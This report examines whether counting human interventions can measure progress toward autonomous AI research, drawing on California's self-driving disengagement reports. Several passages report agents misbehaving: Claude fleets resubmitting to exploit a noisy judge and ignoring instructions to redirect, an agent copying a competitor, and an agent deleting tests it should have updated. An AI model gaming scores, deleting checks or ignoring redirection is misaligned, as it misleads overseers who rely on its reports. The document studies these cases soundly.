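# Measuring progress toward autonomous AI research by counting human interventions

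## Why count human interventions in AI research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building and improving AI systems, including choosing ideas, running experiments and analysing results. Until early 2025, people did nearly all of it, with limited help from chatbots. Since then, the leading AI companies have handed much of the coding and some of the research to agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. People still set the goals and intervene to correct an agent, redirect it or take over the task. The number of interventions per unit of work might be a simple measure of how close AI research is to running without people.

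### How people and agents share the work

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, split AI R&D into four stages. Researchers generate and rank ideas, design experiments (mostly by writing code and building datasets), run them, sometimes across many machines, while watching for signs of failure, and analyse the results. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers and engineers, who described much the same work, plus communicating with colleagues and reading other people's research. All eight expected automation over the following five years to centre on coding and debugging, with humans continuing to form hypotheses and analyse results for longer.

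That guess has held up fairly well so far. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment by mid-2026, but were still well behind them at choosing what to work on.

An agent's role in a research project is easiest to see in a long run with few people involved. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent worked for about ten weeks on a problem in the design of image-recognition networks. In each cycle, the agent read its own research log, proposed a single change with a written reason, edited the code, noted the plan in the log, submitted a training job to the cluster and ended its turn. When the job finished, the agent read the result, kept the change if the network beat the best version so far, and otherwise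 reverted it. It repeated this cycle for roughly 150 jobs.

On an ordinary working day, an engineer and an agent may go back and forth several times. Suppose an engineer asks an agent in the morning to find out why a training run keeps crashing. The agent reads the logs and asks which of two versions of the dataset is current. The engineer answers, then approves its request to restart a job on the cluster. An hour later, the engineer notices the agent investigating a network fault that a colleague fixed last week and tells it to stop. By the afternoon the agent has found the bad setting, but its fix is clumsy, so the engineer writes the last part by hand. Before the fix goes into the shared codebase, a colleague reads the pull request (the proposed code changes) and accepts it.

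People intervene for different reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a sample of 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone, which is not really a failure by the agent.

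### Interventions, units of work and the rate

An intervention is a human action that changes the course of an agent's work after the work has started. The intervention rate is the number of interventions per unit of work. The unit can be a session, a task, a pull request, or a human-equivalent hour, which is the work a skilled person would do in one hour without AI.

The engineer set the task before the work began, so that does not count as an intervention. Telling the agent to drop the network fault and taking over the fix both count, which makes two interventions in one session. Someone who also counts answering the question and giving the approval gets four. The agent's behavior is the same under either count, so an intervention rate means little unless its publisher states what counts as an intervention.

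Safdar and Saadeldin's complete record of their ten-week run has nine entries, including the original research brief and the decision to stop. Excluding those two leaves seven interventions over roughly 150 jobs, or a little under five per hundred jobs. Each adds one to the count, although the seven are very unequal. One was an instruction for the agent to end its turn after submitting a job instead of checking the queue itself. Another included a menu of five research directions, all of which the agent adapted in its later hypotheses.

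Other fields have written down similar ratios. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), on agents for molecular science, proposes a human-intervention rate

$$R_{\rm H} = \frac{N_{\rm gate}}{N_{\rm decision}},$$

where $N_{\rm gate}$ is the number of points at which the workflow requires a person and $N_{\rm decision}$ is the number of consequential decisions in it. Whoever designs the workflow fixes the numerator. It would come out the same on a day when the person waved everything through and on a day when the person rejected every proposal, so it describes the rules of supervision and misses how much correcting the agent needed.

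### Capability, autonomy, extent of automation and progress

If a company reports that its intervention rate has halved, a reader might take this as evidence about capability (what the system can do), autonomy (how much people leave it to do alone), the extent of automation (how much of the research people hand to it) or progress (how fast AI systems are improving). These are easy to confuse because they usually rise together, but each can change without the others.

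When a company gives its staff a better model, capability rises immediately, but permissions, habits and the division of labour stay the same at first. Anthropic's usage data are consistent with this. The company measured how long Claude Code worked before stopping, and found that the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly, without jumping when new models came out, and Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a better model may also finish the same job sooner, which shortens the stretch.

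A user can change a system's autonomy without changing its model or the stages of research it handles. The clearest example is the system described in *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), which takes a research project from literature screening to a drafted paper and offers seven levels of supervision. At one level it runs without human input, at another it pauses at three checkpoints, and at the strictest it needs explicit approval at every stage.

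Existing definitions of autonomy tend to blur the difference between what an agent can do and how independently it actually works. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), following the OECD, defines autonomy as an agent's ability to operate independent of human intervention or guidance. This makes autonomy a kind of capability, but an agent may have the ability and never get the chance to use it.

A test can separate what an agent achieves alone from what it achieves with help. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) does this with TCR@k, the proportion of tasks that an agent completes successfully with no more than k human interventions per task. When k is unlimited, TCR@k reflects only problem-solving capability. Two agents might each finish 80 out of 100 tasks with unlimited help, but with k set to zero, one might finish 70 and the other 20. An ordinary benchmark that allows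 unlimited help would rank them equal, even though the second agent needs much more supervision.

The extent of automation can grow while the intervention rate stays the same. If a company gives the same agent, under the same permission rules, to another hundred researchers, agents do more of the research, but people supervise them just as closely and the interventions per hour of work stay flat. Wider automation can even raise the rate if it spreads to work that needs closer supervision. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open AI model, includes ratings by nine of the model's core contributors of how autonomously AI worked in 11 kinds of R&D task, on a five-level scale. Running experiments and deployment reached level 4, where the AI plans and iterates by itself within goals that people set. Designing model architectures and learning algorithms was rated at level 2 and never above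 level 3, where people must approve the consequential decisions. If a team like that gives its agents more architecture work, automation spreads and the average intervention rate goes up.

Progress can also speed up because a company bought more chips, even if its agents and their supervision stay the same. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate from inside the industry that a company with the most brilliant staff in the world but a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than today's companies do.

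Anthropic's recent history is a messier case, because its research sped up and became more automated but came little closer to full autonomy. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined the company from August to October 2026. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. According to a summary by Globaia, METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, mainly to AI helping researchers. Agents could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) calls most informative.

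It is disputed how much faster researchers must work to speed up overall progress. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that progress doubles once researchers' labour goes about five times faster. Anthropic had put the speedup required at roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would mean something like fortyfold. Counting interventions cannot settle this eightfold disagreement, because the count bears most directly on autonomy. Inferring progress from autonomy requires a separate theory of what holds research back.

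### Why forecasters want another measure

Forecasters care about progress toward autonomous AI research because AI that could do AI research by itself might speed up all later progress, but the trends they extrapolate mostly measure other things. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, argues that forecasters rely on whatever is easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. In July 2025 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on the automation of AI R&D. Its report concluded that the existing evidence, including benchmarks, was insufficient to forecast the trend. The report also warned that new data might not bring the experts into agreement, because they start from different assumptions about how AI R&D works. That warning applies to intervention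 counts too.

A familiar problem with benchmarks is that they saturate. Once scores reach the top, a benchmark can't register any further improvement. SWE-bench gives a model a real codebase and a bug report and checks the fix with the project's own tests. Scores rose from the low single digits to near the ceiling in two years. Scores on CORE-Bench, which requires a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the ceiling fifteen months later. Researchers can build a harder benchmark, but then the trend line starts over.

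Benchmarks also leave out features of real research. Chan and colleagues point to its ambiguous goals, long projects, coordination between projects, and messy feedback. Most benchmarks test an agent working alone, while in companies people and agents work together. Because nobody can intervene during these tests, they don't measure how much intervention the work would have needed. Five of Owen's eight interviewees suggested measuring how much more researchers get done with AI tools, rather than testing agents alone.

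The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much human help the AI needed, although it comes from real work and companies like to quote it. If an agent writes all the code in two pull requests, AI's share is 100% in both, even if the engineer typed one sentence and merged the result for the first, but sent the agent back eleven times and explained the solution piece by piece for the second. The measure also has little room left to rise. At Anthropic it passed 90% in 2026, so it can rise by less than ten more percentage points, however much the supervision changes.

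Measuring the volume of code instead doesn't help much. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says that figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A commenter on a post by Thomas Kwa of METR considered the limiting case in which coding is instant. If half of a researcher's time goes to other work, and research needs coding and other work in fixed proportion, useful output can at most double, and code beyond twice the original amount adds nothing to the research.

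Epoch AI lists over sixty AI R&D tasks, each rated from 0 to 5. The upper ratings depend on how much a person directs the work. At 3, the AI does large chunks of the task under close human direction. At 4, it does most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and corrects its course. At 5, there is little or no human involvement. These ratings are much closer to what forecasters want, but Epoch AI admits they are quite subjective. Interventions are events that leave a trace in a log, so in principle two people using the same definition could count them and agree. Anthropic already cites a year of steady decline in how often its staff "correct, redirect, or take over mid-task".

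It is still unclear whether the number of interventions per unit of work can track how autonomous AI research is becoming. The closest precedent is self-driving cars, which were tested with a person ready to take over. California required companies to report each test car's disengagements, the moments when it left autonomous mode because the system failed or the driver took control. The state published these reports for years, long enough to compare the counts with how the cars later performed without a driver.

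## California's disengagement reports for self-driving cars

In 2014, California began requiring companies to get a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before testing self-driving cars on public roads. According to Autoblog (2014), a company had to register every car and driver, put the drivers through a defensive driving course and carry $5 million of insurance. A one-year permit cost $150 and covered ten cars and twenty drivers. Permit holders also had to report to the state each year how often their cars had disengaged.

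### Who had to report, and what

Every permit holder had to report disengagements, including companies that tested cars with nobody in the driver's seat. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as any switch out of autonomous mode "when a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when safe driving required the test driver to take control immediately. In a car without a driver, a deactivation counted if the safety of the car, its passengers or the public required it.

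Under this wording, a test driver who took over to park for lunch did not have to report it, but one who grabbed the wheel because the car seemed not to have noticed a cyclist probably did. The second case depended on whether safety had required the takeover, and companies decided this in different ways.

Each report covered the twelve months to 30 November and was due by 1 January. A new permit holder's first report covered the period from the day it received the permit to 30 November of the following year. A company that received its permit in January 2016 therefore reported nothing until the end of 2017, almost two years later.

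For the disengagements, the company had to state:

- the type of road, from interstate to parking facility
- whether a driver was on board
- who or what ended autonomous mode (the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger)
- what caused it, in language plain enough for a non-technical reader

The company also had to report how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode on public roads each month. Readers could use the mileage to calculate the rate of disengagements per mile. With only a count of disengagements, a company could have appeared to improve just by testing less.

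Companies that did no testing filed reports too. In one year, according to CollisionWeek, 33 permit holders reported that they had not tested on California's public roads, and the DMV suspended the permit of a company that failed to file. Readers could therefore distinguish companies that had driven no test miles from those that had failed to report.

California's disengagement reports left out testing on private tracks, in other states and in simulation. They also left out simpler driver-assistance systems and any car that a company ran under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service.

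### Working out miles per disengagement

The regulation asked for miles and disengagements, but not for a ratio. Anyone who wanted one added up the monthly mileages of all the company's cars and divided by the number of disengagements:

$$\text{miles per disengagement} = \frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{m} d_{c,m}}{N}$$

Here $d_{c,m}$ is the distance car $c$ drove in autonomous mode in month $m$, and $N$ is the number of disengagements the company reported for the whole period.

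Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, makes a good example. Harris (2017), in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, gives its totals for 2016. Its 60 cars drove 635,868 miles and reported 124 disengagements, so

$$\frac{635{,}868}{124} \approx 5{,}128 \text{ miles per disengagement.}$$

Some people prefer to count disengagements per 1,000 miles. Waymo's rate fell from 0.8 in 2015, or one every 1,250 miles, to about 0.2 in 2016. By this measure, its cars needed their drivers about a quarter as often as a year earlier.

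The same arithmetic gives misleading results when the testing is small-scale or unusual. Bosch, the car-parts maker, reported over 1,400 disengagements in 983 miles, or one every 0.7 miles. By this measure, Waymo's cars went more than 7,000 times as far between disengagements. Harris warned against reading the gap as a difference in safety, since each company counted in its own way and several used their permits for short engineering projects.

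Tesla reported no disengagements in 2015, which could mean that its cars never needed to disengage or that they never tested on a public road in California. For 2016 it reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles, or about one every three miles. Nearly all of them came from four cars over one long weekend in October, when Harris suggests Tesla may have been filming a promotional video. The yearly average therefore mostly reflects that weekend.

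### Figures for the whole industry

Nine companies that tested on California's public roads in 2016 reported a total of 2,578 disengagements. Harris described this as a failure about every three hours, which is correct as an average over all the hours in the year but ignores how many cars were on the road.

Dividing by miles driven is of limited help, because a single company can strongly affect the industry average. Waymo drove over 95% of all the miles in 2016, so the industry's total was under 670,000, or about 250 miles per disengagement. No large company was close to that average. Waymo drove 5,128 miles per disengagement, while the other eight companies together had 2,454 disengagements in fewer than 34,000 miles, or one every 14 miles or less. Bosch alone accounted for more than half of the industry's disengagements and well under 1% of its miles. Without Bosch, the industry's average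 miles per disengagement would have more than doubled.

By 2019 the leading companies' cars were driving much farther between disengagements. Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement that year, about two and a half times its 2016 figure. Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors, averaged 12,221 and had improved much more steeply. In June 2015 its cars drove less than five miles and disengaged at a rate of over 500 per 1,000 miles. By September 2016 they were driving over 2,000 miles a month with fewer than 3 disengagements per 1,000 miles, and the 2019 average works out to about 0.08 per 1,000 miles.

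The amount of testing also changed enormously, and not always upwards:

| Reporting period | Autonomous test miles on California's public roads |
|---|---|
| 2016 | under 670,000 |
| 2016–17 | about 500,000 |
| 2017–18 | over 2 million |
| 2022–23 | over 9 million |
| 2023–24 | 4,498,066 |
| 2024–25 | over 9 million |

The second and third rows come from CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicles Permit Holders Report More Than 2 Million Test Miles* (2019) and cover only cars with a safety driver. The fourth and fifth come from the Escalon Times' *Test miles logged by autonomous vehicle permit holders*, which splits the 2023–24 total into 3,945,171 miles with a safety driver and 552,895 without one.

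The drop in 2023–24 needs careful interpretation because the totals depend on which companies are testing. According to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*, 20 of the companies with testing permits did no public road testing in that period, and nine left the programme. A successful company could also disappear from the figures, because its cars stopped generating disengagement reports once they drove under a deployment permit. An AI company would create the same problem if it counted interventions only while an agent was on trial, because the rate would then exclude agents in everyday use.

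### What the reports were good for

Despite these faults, California's reports were the only standardised measure in the United States of how often a test car needed its driver. They came out every year, and anyone could read them. When Uber pulled its self-driving cars out of San Francisco rather than apply for a permit, it went on testing in Arizona and Pennsylvania, which did not ask companies to report disengagements.

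A company could still present its results favourably, but it had to fill in the same form as its competitors every year. Outsiders have no such reports for AI research, so when Anthropic cites a steady decline in how often its staff correct or take over from Claude, they cannot look up the underlying counts.

The details in the reports were often more useful than the ratio of miles to disengagements. Harris could spot Tesla's unusual weekend because the report showed more than a yearly total. Waymo's report attributed 51 of its 124 disengagements to software problems, which shows its engineers' main difficulty better than the average of 5,128 miles per disengagement does. Safety researchers also used the descriptions of causes to study which failures made drivers take over and under what conditions.

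The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) describes the reports as a way to see what each permit holder was doing, and says the DMV did not design them for comparing companies. An earlier DMV notice, as reported by CollisionWeek, also cautioned against broad conclusions about what the technology could do. Journalists still used the reports to rank companies. The fairest use was probably to follow one company over several years, provided it kept counting disengagements in the same way and driving on similar roads.

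### How California replaced them

The reports for December 2024 to November 2025 were the last of their kind. The California DMV had planned to give disengagements a bigger role in a large revision of its self-driving rules, which it proposed in April 2025. A company that wanted to test without a driver would have had to report every disengagement from the previous year, explain what caused each one and describe what it had done about it (*Initial Statement of Reasons*, 2025). The department wanted this as evidence that the cars could drive safely with nobody in the driver's seat.

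The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) describes the industry as "collectively opposed to expanding disengagement reporting". By its revision of December 2025, the DMV had changed its position and favored replacing the reports altogether. It published a second revision in January 2026 and announced the final rules on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

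The new rules that the DMV adopted removed the duty to report disengagements, but a company testing with a driver must still report each time the driver takes over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road, but not choosing a destination. The failure is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from doing its part of that work reliably.

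For each of these takeovers, the company must give the date, time, location to four decimal places and underlying cause. The causes fall into set categories, including software issues, hardware issues, weather and the actions of other road users. The company must report the failure even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened. This matters because Waymo had used simulations to decide which of its drivers' many takeovers to report.

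A car with nobody in the driver's seat needs a different measure. Companies testing such cars must report immobilisations, in which the car stops in a travel lane and cannot continue driving by itself. The report includes how long the car was stopped before a person drove it, what else the company tried first, how the car eventually moved and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle.

All companies with testing permits must also report their miles and any hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Braking counts as hard if it slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, at a rate above 5 metres per second squared for half a second or more. A computer can apply this rule to a car's logs without anyone judging whether the driver's concern was justified.

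The new rules also cover cars in commercial service, which the disengagement reports never did. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) calls for quarterly reports from companies with deployment permits. These companies report immobilisations if their cars need no human to take over, and system failures if their cars still rely on a person as a fallback.

The new rules came into force on 28 April 2026, but the monthly reports became compulsory only 120 days later, on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. This seems to leave a gap of almost nine months, because the last disengagement reports stop at the end of November 2025 and no company had to report takeovers in any form between then and late August 2026.

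The break in the series will last much longer than the gap, because the new count of system failures leaves out many events that the old count included. Dividing miles by system failures still gives a number that looks like the old one, but it should come out higher even if the cars are no better. Anyone following a company's progress therefore has to start a new trend line, as AI forecasters do when they replace a saturated benchmark.

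### The DMV's reasons, and how far they carry over

The DMV's main stated reason was that disengagements are too weak an indicator of safety. Companies had argued in their comments that disengagements, immobilisations and system failures all capture similar situations, in which the system stops driving. They said disengagements had the weakest link to safety of the three, because drivers often took over for routine reasons or at their own discretion when nothing had failed. The DMV accepted this argument and also wanted to spare companies the work of reporting many harmless events.

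The DMV's final statement describes the old duty as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones, but the regulation covered only failures and takeovers that safety required. Companies did not have to report a driver taking over to stop for lunch. If routine takeovers were filling the reports, some companies were reporting more than they had to, and the DMV could have clarified the definition instead of dropping it. But a clearer definition might not have worked, because someone would still have had to judge whether each takeover was necessary.

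The new definition also has a weakness. Suppose a test car's sensors and software are all working, but the car misjudges the speed of a bus and starts to pull out in front of it, so the driver brakes. The old definition covered this because safety required the driver to act. The new one covers it only if the misjudgement counts as a malfunction or degradation. It might, since the listed causes include software issues, but a company could also argue that the system worked as designed and made a bad decision.

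Such bad decisions are a large part of what people correct in AI research. The agent that spent a morning on a network fault that a colleague had already fixed was not malfunctioning, so a count limited to malfunctions would have missed the engineer's intervention.

The DMV's purpose also differed from that of AI research. It wanted to know whether the cars were dangerous, and a cautious driver who takes over too early only adds noise to that assessment. Someone measuring autonomy has more reason to count these early takeovers, because a car whose driver keeps taking the wheel is not driving itself, however safe it may be. Even then, some takeovers are unrelated to the car's abilities. If a company tells its drivers to take over near every school, the count will partly measure how many schools are on the route.

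## Deciding what counts as an intervention

California gave every company the same definition of a disengagement, but the companies applied it differently. In November 2017, a Cruise test car was on a crosswalk in San Francisco when the light turned red, and the test driver took manual control and drove through the junction. According to Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country*, Cruise didn't include this takeover among the four disengagements it listed for that month. Cruise said the driver took over only to avoid blocking the crosswalk, not because the system had failed or safety required an immediate takeover.

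That is a defensible reading of the rule, although a person did have to finish the manoeuvre.

### How companies counted differently

Cruise reported only "qualifying" disengagements from what it called "planned tests", and it declined to explain what "qualifying" meant. For November 2016 it reported six disengagements in nearly 2,300 miles in San Francisco. A person involved in the testing said that a single car normally had four or five safety-related disengagements every couple of hours, within several dozen miles. If "several dozen" means about 50, that rate implies around 200 disengagements over 2,300 miles. This estimate is rough and comes from one anonymous source, but even a tenth of it would be about three times the official count.

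Nissan left out disengagements at the start and end of a drive, while Nvidia included them. If a car makes 20 one-mile trips without a mistake and the driver takes over at the end of each, it has no disengagements by Nissan's rule and one per mile by Nvidia's. Bigelow (2018) warned in *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* that some companies reported events nearly identical to ones that others left out.

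The choice of definition can also reverse a trend. *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* (Morris, 2017) gives two figures from leaked Uber documents for the week ending 8 March 2017. Drivers took over every 0.8 miles, but took over to prevent a serious accident only every 200 miles. Uber's cars drove just over 20,000 miles that week, so the first figure implies about 25,000 takeovers and the second about 100. In an account republished by MyJoyOnline, miles between takeovers of any kind fell from 0.9 in January to 0.8 in March, while miles between critical takeovers rose from 125 at the start of February to 196.

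Waymo tried to separate the necessary takeovers from the rest after the event. Companies train their test drivers to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable, so many takeovers turn out to be unnecessary. Waymo's engineers replayed the recorded scene in a simulator to see what the car would have done without the driver. In Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), the consultant Brad Templeton lists what a replay can reveal:

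- the driver was overcautious and nothing was wrong
- another road user caused a tricky situation
- the car would have done something undesirable but safe
- the car would have done something dangerous, such as leaving its lane, with nobody there to hit
- the car would have hit something, with harm ranging from none to a death

A company still has to decide where on this list to start counting. If it counts only collisions, it leaves out a takeover in which the car would have missed a cyclist by a hand's width. The simulation also relies on an assumption about how that cyclist would have reacted.

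The "critical" disengagements reported for Tesla cars are a current example of the same problem, although Tesla did not define the category. Owners who use Full Self-Driving, the company's supervised driving software, log their takeovers on a volunteer website, the FSD Community Tracker. A takeover is critical if it prevents an accident, a missed red light or another unsafe action. Taking over because the car is in the wrong lane is non-critical, and a tap on the accelerator does not count as a disengagement. Each driver classifies their own takeovers, and nobody replays the scene to check.

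In January 2025, Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk called a rise from 85 to 724 highway miles per critical intervention "what exponential improvement looks like" (Fortune, 2025). By July, a later Fortune (2025) article reported roughly 340 miles per critical intervention for a newer version. The lower figure covered city streets as well as highways, so it doesn't show that the software had got worse.

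### Choices for AI research

AI research has more borderline cases than driving, because a person can help an agent in many ways without taking over.

One choice is whether to count help that the agent asks for. The rate measures how often an agent needs a person to be available if requests count, but only how often people step in without being asked if they don't. In the second case, a developer could lower the rate by training the agent to ask more. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. About a third of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches, and another 12% requested missing credentials or access.

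*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) found the opposite in a public dataset of almost 18,000 coding sessions, mostly with Claude Code. The agent stopped to ask in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in about 4.5%. These users were open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs, so they may work differently from Anthropic's customers. The two teams may also have counted different things as questions.

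If approvals count as interventions, the intervention rate depends heavily on permission settings. New users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted it rose from 5% to around 9%. Counted approvals would therefore tend to fall as users gain experience, while counted interruptions would rise.

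Users complain after the agent has finished a turn far more often than they interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues call these complaints pushback and found them after about 46% of prompts. Users either interrupted or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts, so counting both gives a rate about eleven times as high as counting interruptions alone.

Pushback also mixes repairs with new information. In the codebook Baumann and colleagues used, a "correction" can fix a misunderstanding, supply missing context or change the requirements. Suppose a researcher tells an agent that a dataset contains duplicates. This repairs an error if the agent overlooked a warning in the dataset's documentation, but if only the researcher knew about the duplicates, a skilled human colleague would have needed telling too. Counting new information of this kind makes the rate depend partly on how well the company documents what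 its researchers know.

*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) shows how much the count can depend on what qualifies as an intervention. Its system, Reboot, uses a team of agents to translate programs from C to safe Rust. Across six programs, a person intervened 29 times. Ten interventions clarified the task and seven clarified the workflow. Six corrected misbehaviour, such as an agent deleting 21 tests that it should have updated. The person also made three design decisions and restarted agents three times after technical faults.

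The managing agent had referred 125 problems upwards. Another agent, standing in for the user, resolved 96 of them, which left those 29 interventions. The same work therefore yields 6 interventions if one counts only corrections of misbehaviour, 29 if one counts all human help, and 125 if one counts all requests for help. Leaving out the stand-in's answers makes sense for measuring how much human labour the whole system needs, but it overstates the autonomy of the agents doing the translation.

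When a person changes their goal, that usually reveals little about the agent. Such changes accounted for 5% of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample. In research, people often change direction because of what they learned from an experiment, so an agent that delivers results faster gives them more occasions to change direction. Counting these changes could make the intervention rate rise as the agent improves.

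Someone could avoid many of these judgements by counting only takeovers. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) defines an intervention as an unbroken stretch in which the person is in control, and also measures its intensity:

$$\text{intensity} = \frac{\text{total human steps}}{\text{total agent steps}}$$

If a person takes 12 steps and the agent takes 48, the intensity is 0.25, whether the person takes over once or six times. This measure works well for web browsing, where taking over means clicking and typing, but badly for research that people steer by giving instructions. Reboot's user never wrote any code, so the takeover count would have been zero.

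People can also let an agent finish and then reject its work at review. Counting rejections makes the rate reflect whether the finished work was good enough. Leaving them out favours teams that never correct an agent but throw away much of its work. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, users deleted almost 30% of the agents' code before committing the rest. The researchers checked 100 of these deletions by hand, and in 92 cases the code did not reappear in any form.

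Counting rework after merging includes mistakes that reviewers missed, so the intervention rate measures quality better but takes longer to become accurate. A bug introduced in March may not surface until June, so the latest months will always look better than they were. Someone also has to decide whether a later fix repairs the agent's mistake or responds to a new requirement.

Finally, an agent may ignore an instruction. Arcadia Impact, an organisation working on AI safety, encountered this in 2026 when it gave fleets of four to six Claude agents research tasks and scored their submissions. One fleet had to collect evidence for a blog post, which an AI judge scored. The agents worked out that the judge's scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same post in the hope of a lucky score. When the researchers told them to do proper research, they kept trying to get a high score, as their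 original prompt had asked.

Counting every attempt to redirect an agent, and recording whether the agent complied, is better than counting only the attempts that change its work. Under the narrower definition, a fleet of agents that ignored every instruction would have an intervention rate of zero. Counting attempts measures how often people thought an agent needed redirecting.

### Interventions made and interventions needed

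All these definitions count interventions that people made, which can differ a lot from the number the work needed. The two are related by

$$M = N - N_{\text{missed}} + U,$$

where $M$ is the number of interventions made, $N$ the number needed, $N_{\text{missed}}$ the number needed but not made, and $U$ the number made without being needed. Suppose a team's agents need ten interventions a month. In one month the team misses two and makes four unnecessary ones, for a total of twelve. In the next it misses five and makes one unnecessary one, for a total of six. The published rate halves, although the agents need exactly as much help as before.

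This distinction requires a definition of "needed." Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, trained small AI models to check a coding agent's actions before it carried them out. The models were meant to intervene only when there was good reason to expect that doing so would give the agent a better chance of completing its task than letting it continue. An agent that opens the wrong file but would soon notice doesn't need help under this definition.

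The definition is sensible but hard to apply, because a log records only what happened. Zhao and colleagues had an AI model label past actions using the recorded outcomes, and human auditors rejected 25.3% of the interventions it proposed. Timing is also a problem, because a person who waits for a visible failure will often step in too late. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,184 failed agent runs in which half had made their decisive error by step 7 and become unrecoverable around step 12, while the first visible failure came around step 16.

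A run can fail without any interventions. When the Reboot team removed the part of their system that breaks programs into simpler versions, one attempt ended after 5.4 hours with no interventions and 13% of the tests passing. One agent had called the original program instead of translating it, and the managing agent later gave up. The full system, translating the same program, passed all of those tests after 90.5 hours and 11 interventions.

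In Arcadia Impact's runs, a supervisor could have erred either by missing misconduct or by correcting a useful departure from the task. In one run, agents had to teach a model some artificial concepts, and the researcher first reported that everything had gone well. Questioning the agents revealed that one had stopped its own run to copy a competitor, and another had submitted more than ten near-duplicates to exploit a noisy score. In another run, agents had to hide a trigger in a model so that it survived further training. They reached the top score immediately, so they invented harder tests and used those instead. This was the most successful run, and ordering the agents back to the assigned score would probably have made it worse.

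### Weighting by time or consequence

A plain count treats a one-word reply and an afternoon of rewriting as equal. One alternative is to give each intervention a weight $w_i$ and divide the total by the amount of work $W$:

$$R_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i}{W}$$

If the weights are minutes of human time, the result shows how much labour the agents still require. Reboot's 29 interventions took about five minutes each, or almost two and a half hours over some 291 hours of running time. But one of Reboot's developers handled all of them, and someone less familiar with the system might have needed longer. Minutes also don't reflect how important an intervention is. Stopping an agent from training on its test data takes seconds but may save a month of work. The total also leaves out time spent reading the agent's output without replying, unless the company records it separately.

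Weighting interventions by the consequences they prevent makes a quick stop count for more when it averts a serious error. A scale for AI research could run from untidy code, through a wasted day of computing, to a false result that changes how a company trains its next model. But someone has to guess what would have happened without the intervention, and a few serious events can dominate the total.

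Tesla's tracker shows how unstable a count of serious events can be. *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* examines a version of the software that seemed to drive 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement. Later versions appeared far worse, but this was a false alarm. The high figure came from a handful of early drives, and Roth puts the true value at 1,500 to 2,000 miles. The share of drives without a critical disengagement barely moved. One later version did have a real fault, but it showed up only in the share of drives without any disengagement, so a count of critical events alone would have missed it.

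### One session under four definitions

Suppose an agent works from 9:00 to 17:00, testing whether a new training method improves a small language model. The researcher supervising it acts twelve times. The table counts these acts under four definitions of an intervention: all human acts, all acts except answers and approvals, repairs of the agent's errors, and takeovers.

| Time | What the researcher does | Minutes | All acts | Except answers and approvals | Repairs | Takeovers |
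|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:20 | Answers a question about which dataset is current | 2 | 1 | | | |
| 9:35 | Approves four training jobs | 1 | 1 | | | |
| 10:10 | Mentions that part of the cluster will close at noon | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| 10:50 | Notices an unfair comparison and has the agent fix it | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 11:30 | Approves more jobs | 1 | 1 | | | |
| 12:15 | Chooses between two tests the agent proposes | 3 | 1 | | | |
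| 13:00 | Drops the largest model from the plan to save money | 2 | 1 | 1 | | |
| 13:40 | Tells the agent to stop repeating runs until one looks good, but it continues | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
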